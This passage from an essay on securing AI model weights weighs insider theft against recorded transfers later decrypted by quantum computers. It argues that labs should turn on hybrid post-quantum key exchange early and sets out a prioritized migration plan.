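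Most of the other methods would give the thief a current model. Some are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant risk. RAND also mentions two leaks of advanced models, Meta's in 2023 and Mistral's in 2024. In both cases, someone with permission to use the model seems to have passed it on, which encryption in transit, however strong, would not have prevented.

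Engineers who spend a year replacing encryptors can't spend that year limiting who can copy the weights. A rushed migration could also interrupt a release or introduce a new flaw that an attacker could exploit immediately.

RAND's list doesn't show how likely each method is, though, so two of its 38 entries could still account for a large share of the risk. Its experts rated how feasible each attack would be against an average technology company with basic security. If a frontier laboratory blocks the easier methods, interception becomes relatively more attractive to a state. The experts disagreed much more about wiretaps and similar methods than about ordinary hacking. RAND warns that strong protection against one category doesn't protect against the others.

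### Why the key exchange should still come early

Most of the work in the migration is finding and testing the connections that need to change. The software part takes little money, computing power or configuration. When Amazon added ML-KEM to three security services, the number of transactions per second fell by only 0.05%, according to AWS News Feed's *ML-KEM post-quantum TLS now supported in AWS KMS, ACM, and Secrets Manager* (2025). Amazon charges nothing extra for it on S3. On Google's load balancers, which distribute incoming connections among servers, it is a single setting. Customers with incompatible software can put off the change only until October 2027, according to Google Cloud's *Post-quantum TLS*.

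A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why a small risk can still deserve early attention. Suppose there is a 4% chance that an insider steals the current model this year, and a 50-week programme would halve that chance. The programme would avoid an expected loss of 2% of the model's value.

Suppose there is a 25% chance that someone records a transfer of the model and a 10% chance that the encryption breaks by 2029, when the model has 20% of its value left. The expected loss from recorded transfers is then 0.25 × 0.10 × 0.20, or 0.5% of the model's original value. Two weeks of software changes would remove most of this loss, and new encryptors would remove the rest.

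| Work | Expected loss avoided | Weeks of work | Avoided per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid key exchange in software | 0.4% | 2 | 0.2% |
| Tighter limits on staff access | 2% | 50 | 0.04% |
| New encryptors | 0.1% | 50 | 0.002% |

Insiders are the larger threat, but the software change is worth five times as much per week as work on insider threats. It remains more valuable unless the chance of a cryptographic break by 2029 is below 2%. Replacing the encryptors is worth far less, so "migrate quickly" is good advice for software but not for hardware that already has a hybrid connection running inside it.

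The calculation leaves out the other data sent over the same links. User records, private training documents and research notes can stay sensitive for decades, so they are worth protecting even if the encryption is broken as late as 2036 or 2046. A laboratory that upgrades a shared link to protect its users' data also protects the weights at no extra cost.

The uncertainty about the date is also a reason to move early. A laboratory that migrates two years too late may lose its current model, and probably won't find out until the thief uses it, whereas migrating two years too soon only means doing a few weeks of work earlier than necessary.

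### An order of work

Google set similar priorities in 2023, before the standards were ready. Schmieg (2023), in *Post-Quantum Cryptography at Google*, put encryption in transit first, then signatures whose keys are hard to change, then other public-key methods. Symmetric encryption came last, "in case we get bored". An AI laboratory could follow roughly the same order:

1. **Before the next large transfer of weights:** turn on hybrid key exchange at both ends of the links that carry the newest models, and remove the classical methods. If a link can't support it yet, send the model on an encrypted disk.
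2. **By spring 2027:** do the same for links that carry user records, private documents and research. Rewrap any backup keys that depend on RSA or elliptic curves.
3. **By mid-2027:** get cloud companies and other partners to commit to named key-exchange methods in their contracts, and check which methods the connections really use.
4. **By 2029:** replace signatures and old hardware. Any equipment bought from now on should support post-quantum methods, which should get easier as suppliers adapt to the NSA's 2027 rule.

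Weights come first mainly because they are sent over few links and protecting them is quick. If protecting long-lived data took the same time, that data should often come first. A month's delay permanently exposes another month of medical conversations. For weights, the same delay only makes the newest exposed model one month younger when the encryption is broken, which raises its remaining value by about 6% (from 18% to 19%, for example).

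Models trained on classified or private documents belong at the very top, because their weights have to stay secret for as long as the documents do.

### Which assumptions would change the order

| If this is true | What changes |
|---|---|
| A state can already break X25519 for about $100 million | Stop sending weights over classical links today, and bring signatures forward |
| No break is likely before 2036 | Long-lived data goes first, and links that carry only weights can wait for routine updates |
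| New models start to keep their value for many years | Old backups of weights need attention as early as new transfers |
| Many employees can copy the weights freely | Limits on staff access get nearly all the effort after step 1 |
| Weights travel only by courier | Step 1 is unnecessary, but the keys to the disks need checking |

The date when a quantum computer can break current encryption matters most. Recorded weights are nearly harmless if that date is far away and most dangerous if it is close. Cloudflare argues that recorded traffic is the main threat while such a computer is far away, and that forged signatures become more urgent as it gets closer. That is right for secrets that last for decades, because early recordings are as damaging as late ones. With weights, both threats are most urgent when the break is close, so a laboratory that learns of an imminent break would have to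 fix its key exchange and its signatures at the same time, and it can finish the key exchange now.
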